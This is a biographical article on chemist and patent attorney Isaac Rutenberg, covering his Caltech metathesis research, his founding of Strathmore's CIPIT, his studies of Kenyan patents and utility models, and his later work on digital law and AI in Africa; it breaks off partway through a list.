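# Isaac Rutenberg: chemist, patent attorney and founding director of CIPIT in Nairobi

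## Training in chemistry and law, and patent practice in California, to 2012

Isaac Rutenberg is an American chemist and patent attorney who works in Nairobi as an associate professor at Strathmore University. In 2012 he founded the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT), a research and training centre at Strathmore Law School, and directed it until 2022. Before moving to Kenya he earned a doctorate in polymer chemistry and practised patent law in the San Francisco Bay Area.

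Rutenberg's Strathmore Law School profile lists four degrees: two Bachelor of Science degrees from the Colorado School of Mines, one in chemistry and one in mathematics and computer science; a PhD in chemistry from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech); and a JD, the standard American law degree, from Santa Clara University in Silicon Valley. The profile dates only the doctorate. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Functionalized Polymers and Surfaces via Ring-Opening Metathesis Polymerization* (Rutenberg, 2005), which he submitted on 13 August 2004, he thanked friends for their company over the previous four years, so he probably reached Caltech in about 2000, after finishing his bachelor's degrees. If he earned the JD after the doctorate, as the order of the profile suggests, three years of full-time study would put it in 2007 or later.

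### Polymer chemistry at Caltech

Rutenberg's adviser was Robert Grubbs, who shared the 2005 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on olefin metathesis. Nearly everything in Rutenberg's thesis, which has 2005 on its title page, depends on that reaction.

An olefin is a molecule with a double bond between two carbon atoms. In metathesis, olefins exchange the pieces on either side of that bond. For example, two molecules that each join a piece A to a piece B can become one A–A and one B–B. A catalyst with a double bond between a metal and a carbon atom carries out the exchange in reversible steps. An olefin adds across the catalyst's double bond to form a ring of four atoms, the metal and three carbons. The ring then splits the other way, producing a new olefin and a new metal–carbon double bond that can react with the next olefin.

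If the double bond is inside a ring-shaped molecule, the same reaction opens the ring and leaves the metal on one end of the opened piece. The metal then opens a second ring and joins it to the first, then a third, and a chain grows. This is ring-opening metathesis polymerisation, or ROMP. The thesis explains why ROMP works using the standard condition that a reaction goes forward only if the change in free energy, ΔG = ΔH − TΔS, is negative. Linking many small molecules into one large one reduces disorder, which makes the entropy term, −TΔS, positive, so the reaction must release enough heat to compensate. Most polymerisations release heat by forming stronger bonds than they break. Metathesis replaces double bonds with others of about the same energy, so it releases almost no heat that way. In ROMP the heat comes from strain in the bent ring, which is released when the ring opens. Many rings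 of five, six or seven atoms have too little strain to polymerise well.

Early catalysts based on tungsten or molybdenum were very active, but many common chemical groups disabled them. Ruthenium catalysts tolerated those groups but worked more slowly. In 1999 Grubbs's laboratory reported a ruthenium catalyst that largely combined high activity with this tolerance, and much of Rutenberg's research tested what it could do.

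One chapter describes how Rutenberg and his co-workers joined dienes, open-chain molecules with two double bonds, into longer chains. Moving the double bonds inward from the ends of the dienes made no real difference to chain length: the average chain weighed about 14,800 grams per mole with end bonds and 14,400 without. They had expected longer chains because they suspected that double bonds at the very ends would slowly turn the new catalyst into a less active form. The experiments did show that the catalyst could work at one part to 10,000 parts of starting material and finish in about a day, while the usual recipe called for one part in 400 and took two to three days.

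The work closest to a product was a way of making insulating layers for transistors, which Rutenberg published with Grubbs and four others in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 2004. A field-effect transistor is a switch in which a voltage on one electrode, the gate, creates an electric field that gathers charge in a semiconductor, letting current flow between two other electrodes. The insulator between the gate and the semiconductor must let the field through but block current. Polymers suit this use because they are light, cheap and flexible. The usual method, spin-coating, spreads a polymer solution over a spinning surface, but tends to leave the film thin at the edges of the electrode, where the insulation can break down.

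Rutenberg and his co-authors grew the film from the surface instead:

1. They covered a gold electrode with a single layer of linker molecules, which hold on to the gold at one end and can take up the catalyst at the other.
2. They dipped it in a solution of the ruthenium catalyst, which attached itself to the linkers.
3. They dipped it in a solution of norbornene, a strained ring, and ROMP built chains outward from the gold.

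After 15 minutes in a concentrated norbornene solution, the newer catalyst had produced a film nearly 2.5 micrometres thick, ten times as thick as the older catalyst's. After 24 hours almost no film remained, probably because neighbouring chains had begun to react with one another and detach. The fresh films also had pinholes that short-circuited the devices, and the group removed most of these by heating the film to 135 °C for 15 minutes.

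The finished transistors worked, but not especially well. In the better set, they carried only 10 to 100 times as much current when switched on as when switched off, a poor ratio for a switch. More than 90 per cent of devices functioned only if the film had been heated and was at least a micrometre thick. The paper is best read as showing that the method is possible, and its authors described further optimisation as work still to do.

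### A patent on alternating polymers

The same laboratory work led to a patent. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention in one country for a limited time, usually 20 years from filing in the United States. In exchange, the public gets a full description of how the invention works. Whoever drafts the patent writes this description and the claims, the numbered sentences at the end that define what the owner can stop others from doing. In a substantive examination, a patent office examiner then searches earlier patents and articles and decides whether each claim covers something new, useful and not obvious to a specialist. The applicant's representative responds by arguing for the claims or narrowing them.

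Rutenberg is an inventor on US patent 6,987,154, granted to Caltech on 17 January 2006, along with Tae-Lim Choi, Choon Woo Lee and Grubbs. *Synthesis of A,B-alternating copolymers by olefin metathesis reactions of cyclic olefins* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2006) describes a way to make chains from two building blocks in strict alternation, ABABAB. Regular chains are useful where a material's properties need tight control, as in food packaging that has to keep gases out. According to the patent's background section, ROMP had seldom produced them because chemists struggled to find two ingredients that the catalyst would add in turn. The inventors therefore added the ingredients one after the other. ROMP first makes a chain entirely of A, with double bonds at regular intervals. The catalyst then opens the chain at those double bonds and inserts B, a diene with a double bond at each end.

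The 46 claims are drafted to cover the idea at different breadths, so a narrower claim may survive if a court or an examiner strikes down a broad one. Claim 1 covers inserting a diene into an existing polymer chain at a diene concentration between 0.2 and 2 molar. A competitor who works at 3 molar falls outside claim 1 but might still fall under claim 3, which sets no concentration but requires an alternating product and a first chain made by ROMP. Later claims are progressively narrower. One limits the catalyst to a general formula with a metal from Group 8 of the periodic table, which includes ruthenium, and others specify which atoms may surround the metal.

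The inventors filed a provisional application, a placeholder that secures an early filing date, on 19 February 2002. They published an article on the method in *Angewandte Chemie* later that year. The examiner cited the article, but because it came out after the provisional filing, it could not count against anything the filing already described.

Drafting such a document takes training in both chemistry and law. If a claim names a single catalyst, rivals can avoid it by changing one group of atoms, but a claim to every conceivable catalyst will cover some that do not work and others that are already known. To find the line between them, the drafter needs to know which substitutions a chemist would expect to succeed and how the law interprets each word. In *Kenya*, a guest post for the African intellectual property blog Afro-IP, Rutenberg (2013) called his own pairing of chemistry and law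 "perfectly natural" in America, where many of his friends had a similar background. He wrote that Kenyans met it with disbelief, and noted that law is an undergraduate subject in Kenya, so most lawyers there have studied nothing else. On his own blog later that month, Rutenberg (2013) said he had once assumed that teaching law to an inventor would be easier than teaching technology to a lawyer, but experience had persuaded him that both were hard.

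Rutenberg did not draft the Caltech patent. Its front page names Dianne Reed and Mark Warzel of the Reed Intellectual Property Law Group as the attorneys, so it is evidence of his work as an inventor but not of his legal work. Strathmore's profile also lists the patent's number with the wrong title, one about "ring expansion". That phrase comes from a related invention, which makes large rings instead of chains. The American patent on that invention, *Ring-expansion of cyclic olefins metathesis reactions with an acyclic diene* (Choi, Grubbs and colleagues, 2006), does not list Rutenberg among its inventors. The mistake may come from European patent records, where an application claiming the same February 2002 filing date appears as the European Patent Office's *Ring expansion of cyclic-olefins by olefin metathesis reactions with an acyclic diene* (2009).

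### Practice in the Bay Area

The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) lets patent attorneys and patent agents represent inventors. Both must show technical training and pass its examination. Attorneys are also lawyers, so they can advise on contracts or go to court as well as prepare and argue patent applications. Agents need not be lawyers and do only the work before the office. The USPTO's *Roster 1976 January through December 1976* (1976) already distinguished agents from attorneys, marking each agent with a number sign. Rutenberg is an attorney in the United States, registered with the USPTO and the California State Bar according to Strathmore, and a registered patent agent in Kenya. *Isaac Rutenberg*, a profile on the site of Open AIR, a research network of African and Canadian universities, also lists him as licensed to practise law in California and patent law before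 the USPTO.

The public record of his practice is thin, and none of these profiles names a firm, a client or a year of admission. CIPIT credits him with more than 15 years as outside counsel (a lawyer hired from outside an organisation's own staff) on intellectual property for companies large and small, universities and research bodies. That total must include work he did after leaving California. He had moved to Kenya by 3 August 2012, when *To patent or not to patent* (Jeremy, 2012) passed on news of a seminar in Nairobi and described him as "a US-based patent attorney now living in Kenya". If he finished law school in 2007 or later, he practised as an attorney in California for about five years at most.

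In Business Daily Africa's *The law professor who looks like ‘Jesus’*, an interview from his years as CIPIT's director, Rutenberg said he had practised patent law in the Bay Area "for a little while", which fits a short stay. The article is imprecise about details, calling him a patent agent in both countries and giving his adviser a "Nobel Peace Prize in Chemistry", but it is the fullest account of what he took from the period.

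He told the interviewer that he had learnt a lot in Silicon Valley about entrepreneurship and how to create, and that its energy was unequalled. His combined scientific and legal training gave him a relatively unusual view of the place. He spoke most about failure, which he described as a rite of passage there, saying that people take a founder seriously only after two or three companies have gone under. He thought that society values failure too little and that people who never fail have never tested their limits. He admitted that he had mostly watched others fail. He had led a fairly comfortable life, and before his thirties he had known the value of failure in theory without understanding it. Asked for his most profound failure, he mentioned an unsuccessful application to be Chief Justice the year before.

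These are impressions, and he offered no case from his practice to support them, but they bear on why he moved from practice into academic work. He described his job in Nairobi as a contribution to the same kind of development he had seen in California, whether or not it produced another Silicon Valley. He also liked doing research in Kenya because he thought "everything needs to be studied" there, while scholars in the United States had trouble finding a niche.

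## Founding CIPIT, teaching, and research on Kenyan patents, 2012 to 2017

Rutenberg's exact arrival date in Kenya is unknown, but he was living there by the month CIPIT opened. In a note for its fifth anniversary, the centre dated its launch and first event to August 2012. That event was probably the seminar on software patents that Jeremy had announced for 14 and 15 August.

CIPIT ran the seminar with iBizAfrica, Strathmore's business incubator. The participants included the USPTO and the Kenya Industrial Property Institute (KIPI), the government office that examines and grants patents in Kenya. The Kenya ICT Board was a major sponsor, and Google also contributed. The first day was for debating whether software patents would help or harm Kenya. The second was for practical advice on patents, copyright, trade marks, trade secrets and domain names, and how to use them in licensing and fundraising.

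Kenyan law did not settle whether software could be patented. The Industrial Property Act of 1989 listed computer programs among the things that do not count as inventions, but Parliament dropped them from the list in the 2001 Act. In an October 2013 post for Afro-IP, Rutenberg concluded that software had therefore become patentable. He was less sure whether it should be. His main worry was the utility model certificate, a shorter and easier form of protection for inventions that are new and useful but may be obvious. A certificate lasts ten years, longer than most software stays useful. He feared that a stock of weak software rights would attract "patent trolls", firms that make nothing and sue many companies at once, expecting most to settle for slightly less than the cost of a trial.

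He acknowledged that very few people had yet filed for software rights in Kenya. In 2021, the country's Intellectual Property Tribunal later held a software certificate for a computerised banking system invalid as a mere method of doing business. Rutenberg recounted the case in the book chapter *Utility Models in Kenya* (2025).

CIPIT first worked on intellectual property and later expanded into digital law and AI. It funds its work through research projects with partner organisations, according to CIPIT's *Who We Are*. One partner is Open AIR, the African and Canadian research network. Rutenberg attended the network's conference in Cairo in mid-2013, and CopyrightX's *Victor Nzomo* describes the Kenyan lawyer as a CIPIT research fellow assigned to the Open AIR project. Strathmore Law School's list of Rutenberg's publications includes the network's 2020 report on how open collaboration helps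 African knowledge-based businesses grow.

### Teaching and Kenyan qualifications

Rutenberg taught technology law, social media law and competition law, according to Business Daily Africa. Space in Africa reports that he also taught Air and Space Law at Strathmore for five years. He was a senior lecturer in 2017 and is now Associate Professor of ICT Policy and Innovation.

He is registered with KIPI as a patent agent. Open AIR also lists him as licensed for patent and trade mark work before the African Regional Intellectual Property Organization, which grants rights that can take effect in several member states. *Utility Model Protection in Kenya* (Rutenberg and Makanga, 2016) explains that a KIPI agent must be either a practising advocate or a science or technology graduate who knows the field, and that KIPI sets no examination. His chemistry degrees would have been enough for him to register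 without being a Kenyan advocate.

His lack of a Kenyan legal qualification counted against him when he applied to be Deputy Chief Justice. Nation's *Interview panel finds DCJ candidate Isaac Rutenberg ‘unqualified’* reported that he had not taken the Kenyan bar examination and did not consider himself an expert on the country's constitutional law. Margaret Kobia, who led the panel, ended the interview and told him that he had practised law for only five years. He answered that the Constitution sets no minimum time since law school. He was probably referring to this application when he later told Business Daily Africa that he had applied unsuccessfully to be Chief Justice. According to the Nation article, he was also practising patent law at a firm called the Science & Technology Law Group while teaching.

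Patent drafting was the skill Rutenberg most wanted to teach. CIPIT and KIPI planned a four-day course for 12 to 15 August 2013, with Rutenberg and KIPI's examiners as instructors. Kenyatta University had scheduled its own five-day course for the week before. Writing in *Diary of a Patent Attorney in Kenya*, AfroTwiga (2013), apparently Rutenberg's pen name, welcomed both courses but warned that a week was only enough for an introduction, because learning to draft takes months or years under an experienced practitioner. He hoped to use the CIPIT course to find a few people with the interest and patience to continue.

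### The inventors who came to CIPIT

In 2013 Rutenberg wrote regularly for Afro-IP and copied the posts to his own blog. They included *Africa and Climate Change Technologies* (Rutenberg, 2013), about a conference at Strathmore, and a series on what a patent lawyer sees in Kenya. Inventors visited him about twice a week. They were more varied than he had expected, and many were in their forties and fifties. About half brought software or mobile ideas, such as apps, mobile money services and social networks. The other ideas varied widely, but biogas and other environmental technologies were especially popular. One visitor guaranteed an end to corruption in a branch of government, and another guaranteed an end to ethnic tension.

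Nearly all of them had searched widely for affordable help with patents without finding any. Yet Kenyan law firms believed there was little local patent work to do. Rutenberg thought the firms had missed this demand because most of their business came from big companies, which did little research. Individuals did most of the inventing, and they distrusted law firms and expected high fees. KIPI told these inventors to find a qualified drafter, but there were hardly any to recommend.

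Rutenberg argued that the shortage of drafters sustained itself. People will learn to draft only if they think they can make a living from it, but having so few drafters keeps the number of applications low, which makes it look as if nobody needs drafters. His own trainees gave him some hope, because lawyers without a scientific background had learnt to write good applications for mechanical devices, although he thought chemistry would always require a formal education.

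At a national science fair in May 2013, Rutenberg saw how poor advice could harm an inventor. One exhibitor had filed a provisional application in 2011 and did not know that it had lapsed. By displaying the invention, the exhibitor had lost the right to patent it in most countries, though Kenya still allowed a year's grace. But Rutenberg also came to doubt how much patents would help the other exhibitors. Many of their likely copiers were small informal workshops, too numerous to sue. Some exhibitors did not plan to sell the same product for more than 18 months, and Kenyan patent law gave them no rights they could enforce in that time.

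### Eighteen months without protection

Rutenberg explained this last problem in a May post on Afro-IP (2013), writing that he dreaded raising it with inventors. The problem comes from two sections of the Industrial Property Act. Section 42 required KIPI to publish an application once 18 months had passed since its filing date or the date of an earlier application on which it relied. Section 55 lets a patent owner stop copiers and claim damages. It also allows compensation for copying before the patent is granted, but only if the application had already been published and the copier knew about it.

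If an inventor filed a first application on 1 March 2013, the 18 months ended on 1 September 2014. If a competitor began selling copies in June 2013, the inventor could not stop the sales for about 15 months or later recover compensation for them. The United States allowed applicants to ask for early publication, but Kenya did not. Several inventors Rutenberg advised decided not to apply. The best he could suggest was to tell competitors that an application was pending, which might deter some or persuade them to negotiate a licence.

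Parliament has since changed the rule. The original text, reproduced in ICT Policy Africa's *The Industrial Property Act, 2001* (2001), has no provision for early publication, and Rutenberg and Makanga found none in 2016. The version that WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, has published includes amendments from 2017 and lets KIPI's managing director publish an application before the 18 months are up if the applicant asks. Under that version, the inventor in the example could have requested publication in April 2013. KIPI also now publishes utility models once their paperwork is in order, without the 18-month wait.

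The amendment resolves most of his complaint, but the managing director "may", rather than must, agree to early publication. Section 55 also gives its remedies to "the owner of a patent", so a court could decide that an applicant must wait for the grant before claiming compensation for earlier copying. However, inventors do not always have to prove what a copier knew, because under a part of the section that Rutenberg's post did not discuss, a written notice giving the published application's number is enough.

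A 2026 bill before the National Assembly would repeal the Act and put patents, copyright and anti-counterfeiting under one statute, according to Adams & Adams' *Key takeaways from Kenya’s new Intellectual Property Bill*.

### The case against Western-style patents

In October 2013 Rutenberg raised his doubts in a Guardian article headlined "Faking it: time to rethink intellectual property in developing countries". He wrote that KIPI had issued 589 patents since 1991 and was issuing about 50 a year, of which between zero and five went to Kenyans. In July the AfroTwiga post had put the number going to Kenyans at up to about 15 a year, but later research supports the lower figure.

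Rutenberg attributed the shortage of local patents to a lack of patent expertise, not a lack of inventions. Training more patent drafters would help, but the training takes years and the work pays little at first, so few people wanted to do it. He then questioned whether the Western model suited Kenya at all, since the country had become innovative with hardly any local patents, and patents therefore could not explain its success. According to SpicyIP's *Rethinking Intellectual Property in Developing Countries*, he accepted that the model brought membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and some protection for inventors, but judged it "not yet helpful to most Kenyan – or African – entrepreneurs". He wanted to help Kenyans use the existing system while giving African governments as much freedom as possible to try something else. The main legal limit on that freedom is TRIPS, the WTO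 agreement on intellectual property, which requires members to offer patents that last 20 years from filing.

SpicyIP mostly summarised the article, but a reader commented that it would be better to improve Kenyans' drafting skills. In *IP in developing countries*, published on Afro-IP, Olivier (2013) agreed with Rutenberg that patent counts are a poor measure of innovation, but pointed out that investors use them anyway. A Goldman Sachs report on South Africa had just listed patents and research spending among the ten areas most in need of improvement. Olivier wanted to spend money on teaching people to use and enforce their rights. He compared a patent system to a fighter jet, which is useless to someone who has not learnt to fly and maintain it.

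Rutenberg was already doing much of what these critics asked for, which exposes a weakness in his argument. If Kenyans receive few patents because nobody can draft them, the low numbers do not show that the system is wrong for Kenya, since few inventors have had a fair chance to use it. Innovation without patents also does not prove that patents would not have helped. The blog posts support his case better, with three problems that training drafters would not fix: copiers too small to sue, products that sell for less than 18 months, and a law that left new applicants unprotected. The two positions are consistent if patents suit a minority of Kenyan inventors, who need skilled help, and most of the others need something different. He wrote something similar after the science fair, when he thought patents made good sense for only a handful of the exhibits.

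### Who obtains Kenyan patents

Rutenberg returned to the question with better data in a 2017 study with Jacquelene Mwangi, a CIPIT researcher. *Do patents and utility model certificates encourage innovation in Kenya?* used KIPI's records up to August 2016. According to CIPIT's summary, KIPI had granted about 725 patents, of which only 87 (12 per cent) were local. That is about four local patents a year since KIPI granted its first patent in February 1994. Foreign applicants mostly used the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an inventor file one international application and then pursue it in many countries.

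By contrast, local applicants held at least 94 of the 108 utility model certificates. A foreign applicant held one, and the records did not identify the holders of the other 13. Kenyans had filed 1,313 patent applications and 609 utility model applications since 1990, far more than were granted. Most applicants were individuals. Companies and universities, which do much of the patenting in richer countries, filed few applications.

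Rutenberg and Mwangi concluded that formal rights had not driven innovation in Kenya. Their best example was M-Pesa, the mobile money service, which became Kenya's most famous innovation without a local patent. The study's figures show that little Kenyan innovation leads to a granted patent, but they are weaker evidence about what motivates inventors, because the study did not compare inventors who expected protection with those who did not. The more than 1,300 applications suggest that many people at least hoped for a patent.

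In his 2025 chapter, Rutenberg reported that local applicants received 65 of the 162 patents granted from 2020 to 2023, or 40 per cent, about 16 a year. He compared this with 23 per cent up to 2016, but that figure appears to be a slip, because it counts all 168 patents first filed in Kenya, and local applicants had filed only 86 of those. Counting just those 86 gives 12 per cent, so the local share more than tripled.

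### Utility models without examination

KIPI's examiners checked whether each utility model was new and useful until 1 May 2014, when KIPI ended the practice, saying it was bringing its procedures into line with the Act. Section 82 lists parts of patent law that "shall not apply" to utility models, including section 44, under which the managing director "may" order a substantive examination. Rutenberg and Lillian Makanga, a CIPIT research assistant, thought this exclusion could forbid examination, remove only the director's choice and so require KIPI to examine every application, or leave the matter to KIPI. They argued that the Act allowed examination and probably encouraged it, since Parliament had required utility models to be new and KIPI cannot tell whether they are new without examining them.

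The change gave them an unusual chance to compare two systems in one country. In about 20 years of examination KIPI had received 412 applications and granted 51 certificates, roughly 2.5 a year. In the next two years it granted 57, or 28.5 a year. To see whether quality had fallen, Rutenberg and Makanga took a random sample of 39 certificates, spread across the whole numbered series, and checked the claims for six kinds of error:

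| Error in the claims | Examined (17 certificates) | Not examined (22 certificates) |
|---|---|---|
| Required linking phrase, such as "characterised in that", missing | 8 | 4 |
| Claim depends on a drawing | 0 | 2 |
| Claims not numbered in order | 0 | 1 |
| Claim not a single sentence | 3 | 6 |
| Wrong format for a claim that builds on another | 9 | 10 |
| Term used without being introduced | 11 | 13 |
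| **Average per certificate** | **1.8** | **1.6** |

They concluded that quality had declined, but the averages do not show a decline. The small improvement comes entirely from the missing linking phrase. Without that row, the averages are about 1.4 for examined certificates and 1.5 for the others, almost no difference in so small a sample. Their case depends on the worst examples. They found claims written as several sentences of narrative, and one that covered a perpetual motion machine, only among the unexamined certificates. In at least three cases, KIPI had rejected an application on examination, and the applicant then obtained a certificate for the same claims by converting the application into an unexamined utility model.

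The comparison has two further limits. Rutenberg and Makanga tested the form of the claims and did not search for earlier inventions, so they could not measure how many certificates covered something old. Also, 50 of the 57 later certificates came from applications filed before the change, when applicants still expected an examination. The sample therefore provides little evidence of how people write applications when they know nobody will check them.

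Rutenberg and Makanga recommended that KIPI resume examining utility models. Their strongest reason was legal certainty. A Kenyan judge had been willing to presume that a registered patent was valid, but could not reasonably presume the same of a certificate that no examiner had assessed, so its owner would have to prove its validity in court. They recognised that examination costs more and usually forces applicants to hire a lawyer. This is a serious drawback in a country with so few patent drafters, and it would mainly affect Kenyans, who owned 99 of the 100 certificates whose ownership they checked. They answered that utility models were not essential to innovation, so granting fewer would do little harm. Rutenberg's preference for a stricter system over one that local inventors found easy to use is hard to reconcile with his Guardian article.

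KIPI did not resume examination. In his 2025 chapter, Rutenberg still held that KIPI had misread the Act, but he viewed the result more favorably, calling utility models "a valuable legal instrument" for local innovators. Local applicants received 200 of the 210 certificates granted from 2020 to 2023.

### Patents on things the law excludes

Examination works as a safeguard only if examiners apply the law. In *Patenting the Un-Patentable*, Nzomo and Rutenberg (2017) tested whether they did by reading the claims of about 400 Kenyan patents, numbered between 1 and 711. They looked for claims covering medical treatment, plants and software. They obtained the claims from KIPI because the public databases they searched did not contain them.

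The clearest violations concerned medicine. Kenyan law allows patents on drugs but not on methods of treating people or animals, a restriction usually justified as keeping medical techniques free for everyone to use. Patent 437 claims a method of treating a disorder by giving a patient an effective amount of a compound. Patent 691 claims the use of a plant extract against conditions including diabetes, HIV and cancer. Patent 1, from 1994, includes a method of controlling ticks by immunising animals. Some other claims, such as one for a dosing schedule, could be lawful depending on how a court reads them.

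Patents on plants and software raised fewer legal problems. The Act excludes plant *varieties*, but European tribunals, which apply very similar rules, have held that a claim to plants in general can be valid even if it covers many varieties. Nzomo and Rutenberg therefore thought that patents on genetically modified roses and a cotton plant that sheds its own leaves would probably be upheld. They also found at least half a dozen patents with software claims, which supported Rutenberg's 2013 view that Parliament had made software patents possible in 2001, as long as they did not claim a business method.

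The study gives examples but no overall rate, so it does not show how common improper medical claims are. It relied on European decisions because no Kenyan court had ruled on the question. It recommended detailed guidelines for examiners, better training for people who use the system, and more legal challenges to doubtful patents. Skilled drafting would also have avoided some violations. In Europe and elsewhere, drafters facing the same ban claim the use of a compound to *prepare a medicine* for a disease instead of the treatment itself, and many Kenyan patents already include claims in that form.

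## Research on digital law and AI as CIPIT director, 2016 to 2021

Rutenberg was still publishing on patents when he began to study internet censorship, digital identity and, later, AI. In Strathmore Law School's list of his publications, the articles from 2016 and 2017 are mostly about patents, utility models and technology hubs, while those from 2020 and 2021 also cover social media during elections, cyber harassment, electronic evidence and AI. He continued some intellectual property work, including a 2021 article on the Kenyan tea sector. He co-wrote most of the digital research, usually with CIPIT staff or members of Open AIR.

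### Internet censorship in Zambia

In an early project, CIPIT worked with the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), which makes free software for detecting online censorship, to look for blocked websites during Zambia's general election of 11 August 2016. They had good reason to check, because four news sites critical of the ruling party had reportedly been unreachable for about nine months in 2013 and 2014.

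Rutenberg wrote the resulting report, OONI's *Zambia* (2016), with four others. Starting on election day, the team spent nearly two weeks testing 1,303 websites from a small computer on the network of MTN, one of the country's three mobile operators. Ninety of the sites came from a list made for Zambia, and most of these carried political criticism or human rights reports. For each site, the software looked up the numerical address, tried to connect to it and requested the page. It then compared the results with those from a control server elsewhere. A mismatch could mean that something on the Zambian network was interfering.

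Ten sites failed consistently in Zambia. None displayed a notice saying that it was blocked, so the authors also considered how often each site failed from the control server. The Organization of American States' human rights site failed from that server only 0.06 per cent of the time, which made its failure in Zambia suspicious. A web proxy that failed 65 per cent of the time was probably just unreliable. The report's summary overstates one case by listing the World Economic Forum's site among those with a control failure rate below 1 per cent, when the rate in the results is about 7 per cent.

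The opposition sites and the previously blocked news sites all worked. The researchers acknowledged that they had tested only one network and had missed the weeks before the vote, so they could not rule out censorship elsewhere or earlier. *Zambia blocks social media amid 2021 general election* (Xynou, 2021) reported that WhatsApp, Twitter and Facebook had begun to fail on the day of the next general election.

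### Cyber law and digital identity

Rutenberg's broadest work on digital law is the handbook *Cyber Law in Kenya* (2019), part of Kluwer's International Encyclopaedia of Laws. It covers subjects from telecommunications licences and software contracts to electronic evidence and cybercrime. Open AIR announced it as co-authored with Michael Murungi, but Strathmore credits Rutenberg alone, as does the book's title page. According to a note in the book, Murungi wrote the first edition, on which Rutenberg based this one. The same page records that Rutenberg had served on the board of directors of the Kenya Copyright Board.

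The handbook describes the law as of November 2018, when Kenya had no general data protection law, so its chapter on personal data draws on the Constitution and separate statutes for communications, banking and other fields. Parliament passed a data protection law in 2019, while the High Court was hearing a challenge to the government's new digital identity scheme.

The scheme was called Huduma Namba, Swahili for "service number". It would put every citizen and registered foreigner in one database, which government offices would use as the main proof of identity. In December 2020 Rutenberg published a short legal commentary on the scheme, *Digital ID and Risk of Statelessness*, with Grace Mutung'u, a CIPIT research fellow. The commentary examines the legislation, the court case and the history of Kenya's Nubians, a community that the British settled in Nairobi after the First World War.

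Their main objection was that people needed a birth certificate or national identity card to enrol, so anyone without these papers could lose access to services that required the new number. Existing rules passed this lack of papers from parents to children. A parent needed an identity card to register a birth, and since 2016 a child had needed a birth certificate to attend school.

The Nubians' case showed that such a gap can last for generations. The colonial register had a code for each major Kenyan tribe but none for the Nubians, who were not recognised as Kenyan. Later governments used the missing code for many years to refuse them identity cards. Even after the 2009 census counted Nubians as an official tribe, applicants had to go before security committees, and officials typically asked for their grandparents' cards. Mutung'u and Rutenberg wanted the government to prioritise people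 without documents. They warned that combining health and welfare records with a system run by the Ministry of Interior would expose vulnerable people to surveillance.

The High Court stopped the collection of DNA and location data but let the scheme go ahead if the government first adopted proper regulations. The government reported about 38 million registrations. Mutung'u and Rutenberg explained how the scheme could exclude people but did not estimate how many were left out. In December 2025, Biometric Update's *Build digital ID systems that address underlying causes of statelessness* reported a similar argument from Caribou, which published a 2019 study of Kenya's identity systems that Rutenberg co-wrote.

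### A survey of AI in Africa

Rutenberg started publishing on AI late in this period. The handbook's final part, on emerging issues, covers social media, the internet of things, data and network disruptions, but AI does not appear in the handbook's table of contents or list of abbreviations. By the end of 2020 he had co-written a survey of AI across Africa, and two more AI papers followed in 2021.

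He was not the first author of any of the three joint papers, and their conclusions are not his alone. Strathmore lists only one piece on AI from these years under his name alone, "Artificial Intelligence and Internet Health in Africa", which appeared in *How to MozFest* in 2020. The joint papers were written before chatbots brought AI into everyday use, and "AI" in them mostly refers to systems that classify, predict, transcribe or translate.

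*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Deployments in Africa* (Gwagwa, Kraemer-Mbula and colleagues, 2020) came out of the Open AIR network. Gwagwa and colleagues reviewed books, articles and reports, and drew more loosely on case studies the network had conducted since 2015. They did no new survey or experiment, and they warned that much of the available information was anecdotal.

To decide what to cover, they compared two existing lists of AI problems, one written with rich countries in mind and the other for developing countries. They left out privacy, which was on both lists along with fairness and jobs, because they were less sure that it needed a distinctly African response. The choice is questionable because their introduction cites Ethiopia and Zimbabwe as countries where governments used AI to control citizens.

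They found AI being used for medical diagnosis, crop monitoring, wildlife conservation, financial services and translation, with examples from Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Uganda and Ethiopia. A United Nations project had tested language software on Ugandan radio broadcasts to find early signs of social conflict. Nigerian farmers could use an AI-based service to hire tractors. Google's laboratory in Accra was trying to compress algorithms so that they could run on mobile phones.

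The paper explains how missing data can lead to women being excluded. In sub-Saharan Africa, 92 per cent of women's employment is informal, and official data collection often misses it. Many Ugandan women could not open bank accounts because they had no identity papers or utility bills, so they left no financial records. An algorithm that uses such records to decide who gets a loan is likely to exclude them again. The evidence that AI benefits women is weaker because much of it is not about AI. It includes coding camps, a Moroccan trading platform and the share of businesses that women own.

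Language software had a similar problem with data. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and many have too little text online to train a translation system. The paper's most encouraging example was Masakhane, a community of more than 140 contributors from 17 African countries. By February 2020, it had published translation results for more than 29 African languages.

Their forecast for jobs was less pessimistic than those of some earlier studies. They expected two different effects in agriculture, which employs about 54 per cent of workers in sub-Saharan Africa. Software that predicts the weather or plans a harvest could raise yields and even increase the need for workers. Robots that pick crops or pull weeds would compete with workers, but few owners would have reason to buy them, because farm wages were low and farms of two hectares or less made up 40 per cent of the farmland. The other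 60 per cent is on larger farms, so the prediction depends heavily on labour remaining cheaper than robots.

The paper also covered policy at national, regional, continental and global level. Most African countries had no dedicated AI policy, and only 17 of the African Union's 55 members had comprehensive data protection laws. In 2018, Mauritius had launched what the paper described as the continent's first full national AI strategy. Kenya's task force on AI and blockchain had published its report in July 2019, but the paper described it as "far from a policy document".

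They made few detailed proposals of their own. They asked policymakers to take account of gender, language, culture and changes in work, and recommended UNESCO's forthcoming guidance on AI ethics as a reference. The draft guidance called on governments to support women entrepreneurs, use AI to help preserve endangered languages, and prevent monopolies.

African governments have done much more since then. *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* describes states writing national strategies and setting up advisory bodies. Kenya and the African Union now have AI strategies.

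### Framing AI through an African lens

In their 2021 paper *AI in Africa*, Wairegi, Omino and Rutenberg argued that AI would develop differently on the continent because of its young population, fast-growing cities and recent adoption of digital technology. They also argued that AI reproduces existing inequalities if nobody intervenes, citing gender bias in recruiting software and racial bias in health software. They therefore argued that people whom developers and governments had ignored needed a say in how Africa adopted AI, and as a first step they tried to identify all the affected groups.

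To do this, they used stakeholder theory, the idea from business ethics that a company has responsibilities to everyone it affects, and treated the whole AI sector as one company. They chose a version in which every group matters in its own right, regardless of its financial importance. They thought this version suited African cultures that value consensus and collective life.

The framework sorts groups by how directly they shape an AI product and feel its effects. Primary groups are closest to it and tertiary groups furthest away. It also sorts them by the kind of claim they can make:

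- **Fair economic opportunity** is the chance to meet material needs and improve one's prospects.
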